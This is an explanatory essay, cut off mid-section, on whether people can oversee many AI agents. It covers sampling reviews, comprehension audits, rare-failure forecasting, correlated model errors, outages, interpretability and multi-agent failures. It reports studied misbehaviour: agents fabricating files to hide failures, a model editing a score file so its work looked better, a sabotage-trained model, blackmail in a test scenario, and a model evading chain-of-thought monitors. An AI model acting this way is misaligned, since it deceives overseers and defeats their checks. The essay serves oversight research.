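The next table shows how many checks this requires. Bodkin and colleagues give the figures for 25% and 5%, and the same formula gives the rest.

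| Share of items with a fault | Checks for a 90% chance of finding one | Checks for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 9 | 17 |
| 5% | 45 | 90 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 23,025 | 46,050 |

If 5% of changes were faulty, ten reviewers who together check 200 changes a day would almost certainly find a faulty one in the first morning. They would need 115 working days to have a 90% chance of finding one if only one change in 10,000 were faulty. By then the agents would have submitted 34,500 changes, three or four of them faulty.

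The table's figures hold only if reviewers recognise every fault they see. If they recognise only one in ten, as might happen with code that passes its tests, finding a 5% fault rate with 90% confidence takes 460 checks instead of 45. The figures also require faults to occur independently. If faults cluster in one project, ten checks on another project will not find them, and the reviewers may wrongly conclude that the whole company's work is sound.

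Deliberate concealment is even harder to detect. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents hid their failures, for example by fabricating files. An agent that could predict which work people inspect might behave well only on that work. Random sampling makes inspections harder to predict, but it doesn't help if the reviewer can't recognise the deception.

Sampling also finds faults only after they have occurred. If a sample shows that 5% of an online shop's product descriptions are wrong, the shop can take down all the descriptions and correct the wrong ones. Actions that nobody can undo, such as sending out confidential data, each need a check beforehand. This is practical if there are few of them and someone can identify them in advance.

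Automated tests avoid the sampling problem because they can check every item, but they find only the kinds of fault someone thought to test for. The port of Bun had to pass about a million checks but still introduced at least 19 faults. Software that flags suspicious behaviour creates more work, because a person has to decide which warnings are real. Srikumar and Nguyen report that security analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and routinely miss important ones.

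### Testing what people understand

Bodkin and colleagues propose "comprehension audits", which sample what people know about the AI-produced work they have accepted. They designed the audits for companies that use AI to develop more advanced AI, where a fault that nobody understands could pass into the next model.

An independent auditor picks a piece of research or engineering, such as a completed experiment or a change in how a model learns, and studies the records without telling the people responsible. The auditor then calls them at short notice to a meeting of about 90 minutes, similar to the oral defence of a thesis. They have to explain what they made, why they designed it that way, how it can fail and what they changed while making it. They can use AI to find and display their work but not to answer the questions.

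Someone in the group must be able to explain each important part, but no single person has to know everything. The auditor also looks for evidence that staff understood the work when they approved it, because they could have studied it just before the meeting. Staff don't have to explain why a model's parameters produce a particular behaviour, which often no one in the industry can do.

The group can pass, pass on condition that it fills certain gaps, or fail. After a failure, the company has to pause the release of anything that depends on the work, including versions for internal use, until the staff can show they understand the work. A department that fails repeatedly loses its permission to release new work and has to withdraw affected releases. Individuals face no punishment, since fear of punishment would encourage them to hide what they don't know.

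Bodkin and colleagues calculate that if staff lacked sufficient understanding of 25% of the work, 17 randomly chosen audits per quarter would give a 99% chance of at least one failed audit. If the problem affected only 5% of the work, the company would need 90 audits for the same chance, which would take 45 weeks at the two audits a week planned for a trial run. An auditor can look first at work that seems risky, for example because nobody commented on the code, but the calculation applies only to audits chosen at random.

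Bodkin and colleagues estimate that the trial's 22 audits would take only about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, not counting training and system access. Staff would need more time than that before the audits, to read and understand work that they now accept without doing so.

Passing an audit would not prove that the work was sound. The participants in *Looks Fine to Me* might have explained the code well even though they had missed its fault, and under the proposed rules an error of scientific judgment doesn't count as a failure of understanding. The auditors may also depend on the company for money or access. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI committed to giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, but neither promised to let them test what staff understand. No company has yet tried the audits.

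Even if the audits worked as intended, they would not give reviewers more time. A company whose staff can understand 200 changes a day would have to limit its agents to about that number or risk failing an audit. It would then progress more slowly than a competitor that let the other 100 through.

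## Do copies of the same system fail together?

A company whose staff can't read all of its agents' work may have other copies of the AI check it instead. But copies of one model share the same parameters, so they share any fault in those parameters, and ten checks may catch few more errors than one. Copies can fail together without communicating or planning anything. Even models from different companies often make the same mistakes, which limits how much a company gains by mixing them.

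Large numbers also have a simpler effect, which is to turn very rare faults into daily events.

### One failure in ten million uses

Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in every 10 million uses. At the same rate, a person who answered 100 questions a day, 250 days a year, would make such a mistake once in 400 years. Epoch AI estimates that ChatGPT sent 4 billion messages a day in September 2025. At that volume, the chatbot would give the dangerous answer about 400 times a day. In June 2024, when ChatGPT sent 451 million messages a day, the same fault would have appeared about 45 times a day.

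Four billion answers from people would also contain many mistakes, so for ordinary errors the failure rate is a fairer measure than the daily total. The total matters when a single failure can do severe harm, for example by giving someone working instructions for a poison. Scale also helps, because users are more likely to notice and report a fault that occurs 400 times a day.

Developers' tests are usually far too small to find such faults before release. A test of 1,000 questions has a 0.01% chance of revealing a fault that occurs once in 10 million uses. For a 95% chance, the developer would need about 30 million questions. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) predicts that events nobody saw during development will become prominent once the public uses a model.

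### Forecasting failures from small tests

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to estimate these risks without running millions of tests. A model's answers vary, so a question that gets a safe answer on the first attempt might get a dangerous one on the thousandth. The researchers measure the probability, however small, that each test question produces the bad behaviour, then look at how the highest probabilities rise as the number of questions grows.

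Suppose the riskiest of 100 questions typically has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a dangerous answer, or 10^−6, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a chance of 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. The method assumes that it keeps shrinking by the same proportion with every tenfold increase in questions:

| Number of questions | Exponent | Chance of a dangerous answer to the riskiest question |
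|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | about 1 in 60 |

Jones and colleagues fit the trend to the ten riskiest questions in the test. They tried this on 2024 versions of Anthropic's Claude, using requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to predict the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over all the test sizes they tried, the average error was larger, a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for a simpler statistical method. Their method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, and the simpler method did so 72% of the time. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give developers false confidence.

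A forecast within a factor of ten can help a developer decide whether a fault needs attention before release, but it can't show that a model is safe for billions of uses. The longest forecasts covered a thousandfold increase in questions, whereas going from 90,000 questions to 4 billion is about a 44,000-fold increase. The method also assumes that the public will ask the same kinds of question as the testers, but people who want a dangerous answer will change their questions until they get one. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) found that the estimated probability of a different rare fault, excessive resource use, varied substantially with the kind of question.

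### When ten checks are worth one

Suppose n checks each miss a fault with probability p. If they miss independently, the chance that all of them miss it is p^n. If their misses all have the same cause, the chance stays at p however many checks there are.

The next table is for hypothetical checks that each miss 10% of faults. In the middle column, half of each check's misses come from a cause that affects all the checks at once.

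| Number of checks | Independent misses | Half of misses share a cause | All misses share a cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.0% | 10% |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 5.0% | 10% |

With half the misses shared, a second check removes nearly half of the remaining risk, and every check after that is almost useless.

Copies of one model can fall into any of these columns. If the model has a 10% chance of missing any given fault, its copies usually miss different ones, and repeated checks work well. If it never recognises one kind of fault, and that kind makes up 10% of the total, every copy misses the same ones. A developer who knows only that the model misses 10% of faults can't tell which case applies.

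A shared cause also changes how failures are spread over time. Suppose each of Anthropic's roughly 30,000 agents has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious failure each day. If the failures are independent, about 30 agents fail every day, and staff can plan for that. If they share one cause, nothing goes wrong for nearly three years on average, and then all 30,000 fail on the same day. The average number of failures is the same, but an organisation that can handle 30 a day may be unable to handle 30,000, especially as its staff will have had no practice.

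### Different models, same mistakes

A company could use models from several developers to avoid shared faults. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested how different such models are, using two large collections of answers to multiple-choice questions and a third set in which models rated how well applicants suited a job. For the multiple-choice questions, they counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

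| Collection | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, as did models with the same basic design. But more accurate models shared more of their errors even when they came from different companies and had different designs. So as models improve, developers may be losing some of the benefit of having several.

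Later work has found the same pattern in newer models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models to judge which of two answers was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were each right 91–93% of the time. But they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent.

Hossain and colleagues express this loss as the number of independent judges that would provide as much information:

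effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they always coincide. For the three leading models, ρ was 0.56, so together they were equivalent to 3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4, independent judges. If ρ stayed at 0.56, even a thousand such judges would be equivalent to fewer than two independent ones.

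The table shows results for the same 400 pairs of answers. The "open" models are smaller ones that anyone can download.

| Judges | Error correlation | Effective number | Accuracy of a majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 leading models from different companies | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| 6 leading models | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| The same 6 and 5 open models | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

Adding weaker models doubled the effective number of judges and made the six judges' vote slightly more accurate, but it was still less accurate than the vote of the best three. A company can get more varied errors by using weaker models as checkers, but those checkers will also make errors more often.

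A majority vote among models can do worse than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 98.4% of questions got a correct answer from at least one of 15 models. A vote among all 15 was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

AI models apparently share more of their mistakes than people do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

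### Are the questions just hard?

Models may make the same mistakes because the questions are hard, just as two students can both fail the hardest exam questions without copying from each other. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) apply this objection to the data that Kim and colleagues used. (Nikhil Garg worked on both papers.) When Jo and colleagues allowed for the difficulty of each question and the appeal of each wrong answer, much of the unexplained agreement between models disappeared. Some pairs agreed slightly less than expected.

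But adjusting for question difficulty can also hide shared faults. Difficulty was judged only by how many models got a question wrong, so questions that expose a blind spot shared by all the models will look hard. Jo and colleagues demonstrated this with 40 very similar programs trained to predict people's incomes. When they analysed only these programs, the errors seemed unrelated. The correlation appeared only after they added other kinds of program for comparison. For the Helm models, they could not tell whether the questions were hard or the models were too alike. In the HuggingFace collection, models with related origins still formed clusters that question difficulty didn't explain.

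When a company uses one model to check another and both miss the same fault, the fault gets through whatever the reason. The reason matters more for choosing a remedy. A different kind of model or a person might catch the fault if the two models share a blind spot, but may not help if the fault is hard for everyone to spot.

Comparing models' writing may help identify models that fail differently, without first knowing which questions they get wrong. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared text written by 38 models. They measured similarity using file compression, which saves more space when two texts contain similar patterns. On ten separate tests, the pairs whose writing differed most had about half as many shared errors, after allowing for chance, as the pairs whose writing differed least. The overall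 relationship was weak, though, and even the most different pairs failed together more often than expected by chance.

### Algorithmic monoculture

When many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, researchers call it algorithmic monoculture, after the practice of planting a single crop that one disease can destroy. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that sharing an algorithm can make decisions worse even in normal conditions, with no shock comparable to a crop disease.

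In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same group of candidates. They choose in random order, and each takes the highest candidate on its list who is still available. A firm can rank the candidates itself or use a more accurate ranking from an algorithm. The firms' own rankings contain independent errors, but the algorithm gives both firms the same ranking. The result depends on two conditions:

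- When two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the first candidate on either list is still better on average than the second candidate on that list.
- The firm that chooses second does better on average if the other firm used a less accurate ranking.

If both conditions hold, then however accurate the firms' own rankings are, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm does better by using, whatever the other firm does. Yet both firms would do better if neither used it than if both did.

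Suppose three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0 points to any employer. A firm's own ranking puts the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm's does so 60% of the time. The figures below use the Mallows model, a standard model of rankings with random errors.

| Rankings used | Average value of a firm's hire | Total for both firms |
|---|---|---|
| Both firms use their own | 1.241 | 2.483 |
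| One uses its own, the other the algorithm | 1.229 with its own, 1.277 with the algorithm | 2.505 |
| Both use the algorithm | 1.236 | 2.472 |
| Both use a much better algorithm (best candidate first 72% of the time) | 1.327 | 2.655 |

Starting from the first row, either firm can gain by switching to the algorithm. The other then gains by switching too, but both end up slightly worse off than if neither had switched. This happens because the firm that chooses second now gets the runner-up from a list that may have had the wrong candidate first. A new ranking would have given it another chance to find the best remaining candidate. The loss is less than half a percent, and it disappears if the algorithm is much better than the firms' own rankings.

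*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) defends shared algorithms against several such objections. Manish Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 paper. Hedden and Raghavan point out that human recruiters also make correlated errors, such as overrating attractive candidates. A shared algorithm could also combine the information that separate algorithms would have used. And if firms are free to choose, some will look for good candidates whom the shared algorithm overlooks. They cite a result that the best possible total is at most twice what firms reach when each follows its own interest, and they expect the gap to be much smaller in most cases.

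This is a good defence of shared algorithms in hiring, but it only partly applies to the supervision of AI. If the number of jobs is fixed, an algorithm that wrongly rejects one candidate leaves a job for another, but nobody gains when every copy of a checker misses the same dangerous fault. The hiring models also measure the average quality of decisions, whereas 30,000 agents failing on one day is a rare worst case.

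### The CrowdStrike outage

A single fault in ordinary software can disable many computers at once. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent customers a faulty update to Falcon, its program for protecting computers from attack. The update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers at banks, airlines, broadcasters and other businesses. ITPro's *Shareholder lawsuit over 2024 CrowdStrike outage dismissed* gives an estimated cost of $5.4 billion.

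Microsoft estimated that the faulty CrowdStrike update affected fewer than 1% of Windows computers (TRT World, *Faulty CrowdStrike update affected 8.5M Windows devices*). The damage was large because many essential services used CrowdStrike. So the share of computers running a program is a poor guide to how much harm its failure can do.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update, but computers that had already received it could no longer start properly, so technicians couldn't repair them over the internet. Someone had to get to each machine, start it in a special mode and delete a file, according to TRT World's *Microsoft alert*. Delta Air Lines reset 40,000 servers by hand and cancelled 5,000 flights. By 24 July about 97% of the affected computers were working again, but roughly 250,000 were not. Some companies needed weeks to recover fully.

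The outage is better evidence of how fast a shared fault can spread than of how long an AI developer would take to repair one, because a developer that runs a model in its own data centres can replace it without visiting its customers.

### Can developers repair every copy at once?

Being identical also makes copies easier to correct. If 10,000 employees misunderstand a rule, their employer may have to train each of them, and some will forget what they learned. If 10,000 copies of a model have the same fault, the developer can test one copy, correct the model and replace them all. Hedden and Raghavan similarly argue that discrimination in hiring may be easier to find and remove if all the decisions come from one algorithm.

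This advantage may outweigh the disadvantage of shared errors when a fault is known and only the developer runs the model. But the developer first has to find a repair that works. In November 2026, a fault at Microsoft disrupted email, video calls and other services in 74 countries for more than 18 hours, according to ynet's *אחרי 18 שעות של כאוס*. The likely cause was a routine change to the settings of Microsoft's servers. Engineers at first blamed a surge in traffic, while an automatic system removed overloaded servers and sent their work to healthy ones, which then failed too. Engineers reversed a recent network change and restarted the servers, but the waiting requests overwhelmed each server as soon as it came back. Although Microsoft controlled all the affected servers, it took most of a day to find out what to change.

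Removing the underlying weakness can take much longer. Falcon could crash whole computers because part of it ran in the core of Windows. OKdiario's *En 2024 un fallo de CrowdStrike afectó a 8,5 millones de equipos* (2026) reports that Microsoft's system for moving security software out of the core became generally available in November 2026, more than two years after the outage.

A repair can also introduce a new fault into every copy. CrowdStrike's update was meant to protect its customers. In November 2025, the internet company Cloudflare made a small change to a file used by one of its security systems. The file grew larger than expected, spread through Cloudflare's network and caused the company's worst outage in six years, according to Computer Weekly's *Texas judge throws out second lawsuit over CrowdStrike outage*. Retraining a model carries a similar risk, because it changes parameters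 that the model also uses for other tasks. A developer can limit the damage by giving the new version to 1% of users first, but the other 99% then keep using the faulty version for longer.

It is also hard to confirm that a rare fault is gone. To be 95% sure that the fault now occurs less than once in 10 million uses, a developer needs about 30 million uses without a failure. At 4 billion messages a day, public use would reach that number in about 11 minutes. But the developer would be testing the repair on the public, and would need a reliable way to recognise any failure among 30 million answers.

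A developer can't repair every copy of a model at once after releasing its parameters for anyone to download. The developer can publish a corrected version, but it can't make anyone install it, and a person who wants the dangerous behaviour has a reason to keep the old one. Other developers may also have built models from the original. The HuggingFace data suggest that these models share some faults. After allowing for other differences, Kim and colleagues found that models with the same basic design agreed on wrong answers about 8 percentage points more often. The people who run models built from the original would each have to find out whether theirs has the fault and then repair it.

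## Can people understand systems this complex?

Engineers can't read a model's parameters the way they read a program, which makes faults much harder to find and repair. Their methods for looking inside models are improving. In 2026 researchers at Anthropic could identify some of the concepts a model was using before it had written anything. In the same year, however, OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of its newest model had become a poorer guide to the model's behaviour.

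A company that understood each of its models might still not understand thousands of agents working together. Groups of agents have behaved in ways that tests of single agents did not reveal. In one recent experiment, however, researchers accurately predicted a group's behaviour after testing single agents under the right conditions.

### Why engineers can't read a model like a program

Suppose a bank's software refuses withdrawals from empty accounts. A line in the program compares the balance with the amount requested. A programmer can find that line, see what it does and change it.

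A language model starts training with random parameters. It predicts the next token of a text, and the training software adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct token more likely. After trillions of tokens the predictions are very good, but nobody has chosen any parameter to stand for a rule. A concept such as "France" corresponds to a pattern across thousands of numbers inside the model, and those numbers are also part of the patterns for other concepts.

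Developers can look up any parameter in their model and repeat any calculation, but they lack an explanation of the model short enough for a person to use. A person reading one parameter per second would need about 317,000 years to read the 10-trillion-parameter model in Dean's forecast, and would learn almost nothing about how it answers a question.

Interpretability researchers look for explanations of AI models that people can understand. One common tool is a probe, a small program that detects a single concept in a model's internal numbers. Probes take little computing power, but they can pick up information that the model never uses. Other methods break the internal numbers down into many recurring patterns, which researchers must then interpret. Some methods produce descriptions in full sentences, but these may describe things that aren't in the model.

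### Reading concepts before the model writes them

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a cheaper method, the Jacobian lens. A model processes each token through a series of layers, and each layer passes on a long list of numbers called an activation. The lens translates an activation into a list of words in three steps:

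1. The researchers took 1,000 texts and calculated how a small change to the activation at a given layer would change the model's final activations, both for the same token and for later ones.
2. They averaged these effects over all the texts. The result for layer ℓ is a table of numbers, J_ℓ.
3. To read an activation h_ℓ, they multiply it by J_ℓ and then apply the model's own last step, which gives every token in its vocabulary a score.

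In symbols:

scores = W × norm(J_ℓ × h_ℓ)

Here "norm" rescales the numbers, and W is the model's table for turning a final activation into token scores. The highest-scoring words are those the activation tends to make the model write, immediately or later. Averaging over many texts picks out concepts the model could put into words in many situations, not just the word it is about to write.

In an example from Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), researchers asked Claude for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The lens showed "spider", a word that appeared in neither the question nor the answer. When they replaced the "spider" pattern with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6 instead of 8. In another test they replaced "France" with "China", and Claude's answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency changed to match. So the model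 was using these patterns to work out its answers.

The patterns make up a small part of what happens inside Claude. About 25 are typically active at once, and they never account for more than 10% of the variation in the activations. But when Gurnee and colleagues removed the most active ones, Claude's accuracy on questions that needed several steps of reasoning fell almost to zero, though it still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before.

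The most useful results for oversight concern behaviour that a reader of the output might miss. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the model was supposed to improve a system's performance score but edited the file containing the score instead. The lens showed "manipulation" as the model typed the false values. Researchers had also trained another model to sabotage code, and the lens showed words such as "secretly" and "fraud" even when that model's answers to ordinary requests looked normal.

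A third case casts doubt on some safety tests. In a staged scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could have blackmailed an executive who planned to shut it down, but it never did. The lens showed "fake" and "fictional" while the model was still reading the emails. When the researchers suppressed the patterns for such words, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. Its good behaviour therefore seems to have depended partly on recognising that it was being tested.

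These cases show what the lens can find, but not how often it would miss a harmful plan. Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that it is enough for monitoring, and they describe several gaps:

- It gives a list of words without showing how they are related. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could belong to many different thoughts.
- It works with single tokens, so it shows a concept like "prompt injection" as two separate words and may miss others altogether.
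- Some of its word lists make no sense to the researchers.
- Well-practised behaviour can bypass these patterns. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French", Claude named a French author instead of a Spanish-language one, but it went on writing fluent Spanish.

The last gap is the most worrying for safety, because training might turn a harmful behaviour into a habit that the lens can't detect. Also, most of the experiments used Anthropic's own models, though Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an outside explanation of the method, reproduces a small example on a model anyone can download.

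### When written reasoning becomes less informative

People can also check a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. This needs no special tools, and software can search the text for signs of trouble. But checking works only if the model writes down the reasoning that matters.

In the Jacobian lens experiments, removing the patterns hurt Claude's performance on school mathematics problems much less when it wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. This suggests that written reasoning can replace some internal reasoning. If so, a model that can do more reasoning internally may need to write less of it down.

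OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what appears in its chain of thought and is less likely to write anything incriminating there. When testers instructed it to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI's safety documentation, as quoted by Gizmodo, calls the change a "substantial decrease" in monitorability.

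OpenAI also says that Astra is better aligned than its predecessor. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Better behaviour is a plausible explanation, since OpenAI's evidence of evasion comes largely from tests that told the model to evade. But a model could also receive fewer flags because its reasoning reveals less, which makes the lower count harder to interpret. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text, and it concludes that developers need ways to audit models other than reading their chain of thought.

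According to Fortune (2026), Astra reportedly uses a "looped" design, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly so that the model can do more computation before it writes each token. Several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the design and extending it until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard.

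### Three Mile Island and normal accidents

Even designers and operators who understand every part of a system may fail to foresee how the parts will affect one another. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow called this interactive complexity. He argued that some accidents are unavoidable in systems that have this property and are also tightly coupled, meaning that the parts depend on each other so closely that a fault spreads before anyone can step in.

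His best-known example is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. At about 4 a.m., pumps stopped supplying water to the steam generators, which carried heat away from the reactor. Backup pumps started automatically, but workers had left their valves closed after maintenance, so no water got through. As pressure in the reactor rose, a relief valve opened to lower it. The valve should have closed again within seconds, but it stuck open and cooling water began to escape.

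A light in the control room went out when the system signaled the valve to close, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. Another instrument showed a high water level because steam forming in the reactor was pushing water into the tank it measured. The operators had learned never to overfill that tank, so they cut back the emergency cooling water. More than two hours passed before someone stopped the leak by closing a second valve. By then the reactor's core was badly damaged, and part of it melted. The radioactive releases were small and had no detectable effect on people's health.

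None of the individual faults was remarkable. The operators' decision was reasonable given the instruments in front of them, though it looks foolish to anyone who knows that the valve was open. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the way the system is built, even if they are rare. The table gives some of his examples.

| | Loose coupling | Tight coupling |
|---|---|---|
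| Simple interactions | Post offices | Dams |
| Complex interactions | Universities | Nuclear plants |

Unexpected problems are common at a university, but most don't need an immediate response. When a dam fails, everything downstream is in danger, but people can usually see how one event leads to the next. In a nuclear plant, problems can be unexpected and also spread quickly, because the plant's parts are tightly coupled. These two difficulties call for opposite kinds of management. Operators need freedom to investigate surprises, but tight coupling requires them to follow fixed instructions immediately.

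Extra safeguards don't always help, because each one is another part that can fail or confuse people. In 1966, a loose piece of metal blocked the coolant in the Fermi reactor near Detroit, and part of the fuel melted. The metal came from a safety feature that engineers had added late in the design.

An important weakness of Perrow's theory is that it doesn't predict how often accidents will happen. It also has no scale for measuring complexity, so an engineer can't use it to calculate whether a particular system is safe enough.

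### A company full of agents

In a hypothetical software company, AI agents share a database and a system for releasing updates. One agent deletes a table of old records that appears to be unused. A second agent uses that table to count customers' errors, finds no records and reports zero errors. A third agent is instructed to release the next update whenever errors are low, so it releases one that doesn't work. Each agent followed its instructions, but the report of zero errors misled the third, much as an indicator light misled the operators at Three Mile Island.

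The number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of agents. A group of n agents contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs. The 64 copies that ported Bun formed 2,016 pairs, while Anthropic's roughly 30,000 agents could form about 450 million. Most of these pairs will never interact directly, but any agent that changes a shared file can affect every agent that reads it.

A company can reduce this number by keeping agents apart. If it divided 30,000 agents into 3,000 groups of ten, with no tools shared between groups, only 135,000 pairs could interact. This works only if the separation holds, which it did not for the roughly 1,200 agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests.

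Software companies can also choose, to some extent, how tightly coupled their systems are. They can hold updates for a day, send them to a few customers first and keep backup copies of their data, whereas the operators at Three Mile Island could not make the reactor heat up more slowly. In the example above, a one-day delay might have given someone time to wonder why errors had fallen to zero. This makes Perrow's argument less worrying for AI agents than for reactors, as long as companies accept the delays, which take away some of the speed that made the agents attractive.

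Adding an agent to monitor the others could help, but it could also create new problems. A monitor that reverses suspicious changes might reverse an urgent repair, much as the automatic protection in the Microsoft outage made more servers fail.

### Organisations that rarely fail

Some organisations run dangerous and complicated systems for years with very few serious accidents. "Working in Practice but Not in Theory", a 1991 article by Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini, describes several, including air traffic control and US Navy aircraft carriers. On a carrier, crews land jets on a short, moving deck at night, and even a junior sailor can stop a landing if something looks wrong.

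High-reliability theory, which grew out of this research, attributes the record to constant training, several people checking the same thing, and a culture in which staff report mistakes. These organisations also deal with Perrow's management problem by following strict rules in normal conditions and letting the people with the most relevant knowledge take charge in an emergency.

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories using the history of American nuclear weapons. He found many dangerous incidents that outsiders had known little about, even though the absence of an accidental nuclear war had seemed to favour high-reliability theory. One night during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at a base in Minnesota mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, fired at it and set off the sabotage alarm. Faulty wiring turned the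 alarm into an order for nuclear-armed aircraft in Wisconsin to take off, and an officer stopped them on the runway.

Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory fitted this record better. He also found that organisations learned less from such incidents than they could have, because people had reasons to conceal their mistakes. A long period without disaster is also weak evidence of safety. A system with a 2% chance of disaster each year has about a 45% chance of lasting 40 years without one.

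AI companies could adopt some high-reliability methods more easily than a navy. They can run the same emergency drill thousands of times and share the lessons of an incident with every agent at once. But extra checkers add less protection if they are copies that make the same mistakes. Air traffic controllers and carrier crews have had decades to learn their systems, whereas AI companies release new models every few months.

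### What tests of single agents miss

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, found that teams of agents can bypass members who object, the opposite of what happens on an aircraft carrier's deck. In their simulated consulting firms, agents with different jobs emailed one another to produce a business plan. When some agents refused to work on a questionable plan, the others stopped emailing them and carried on.

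Single agents were given the same tasks as the teams. Ten tasks were based on conduct that American regulators had penalised, such as discriminatory lending, and two involved writing software where profit conflicted with safety. On average, the teams did better on business goals but followed the developer's rules for good behaviour less closely. With Claude Opus 4.1, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams for following those rules on the consulting tasks, on a scale from 1 to 7. Single agents refused more often, and refusals automatically received a high score, but the gap was still 2.27 points when refusals were excluded.

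Dividing the work seems to have caused part of the problem, because agents focused on a narrow task lost sight of ethical limits on the whole project. Simple forms of review did not close the gap. The scores came mostly from an AI grader, whose ratings agreed only moderately with people's (a correlation of 0.57). However, the human ratings also favoured single agents. Shen and colleagues chose tasks that put profit and ethics in conflict and don't claim that every model behaves this way. The study shows that a model can pass a safety test alone and do much worse in a team, but it doesn't show how often this happens in real companies.

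Agents can also fail together even when each follows its own rules correctly. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, trained one model on American driving rules, which require drivers to move right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, which require them to move left. When the two models shared a simulated road, they blocked the ambulance in 31 of 40 trials, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Testing either model alone would not have revealed the problem. The researchers call the experiment simple, and it used an old model, GPT-3.5. Cars that could communicate might have avoided most of the failures.

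In one experiment, GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles. The articles became less accurate with each rewrite. A company that tested one rewrite and found few errors could still get a badly distorted article after several rewrites.

More capable agents don't necessarily do better in groups. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026), four agents decided whether to use a resource that could serve only two. Larger models, such as GPT-4, overloaded it 72.5% of the time, and smaller ones 53.8%. If each agent had tossed a coin, they would have overloaded it about 31% of the time. This is probably because agents that reason in the same way reach the same answer at the same time, so some randomness would have helped.

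Other experiments have studied agents that interact repeatedly. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), agents that seemed unbiased when tested alone became biased towards particular conventions as a group. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) simulated situations in which selfish choices benefit the individual but leave everyone worse off. When successful strategies could spread, larger groups ended up mostly selfish and did poorly as a whole. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) notes that most studies compare a group with a single agent, so they show little about how the problem changes as the group grows.

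### Predicting a group from one agent

A group's behaviour may surprise researchers only because they tested its members in the wrong conditions. Baumann and Starnini (2026) simulated a social network of 1,000 agents in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*. Each agent was told how many of the accounts it followed had shared a political post, then decided whether to share it too. The post could spread widely or die out, depending on its content and on how the agents were connected.

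The researchers then tested single agents outside the network. For each post, they varied how many accounts the agent followed and how many of those had shared it, and asked the model 200 times for each combination. They expressed the results as a function:

f(m, k) = the chance that an agent shares a post when m of the k accounts it follows have shared it

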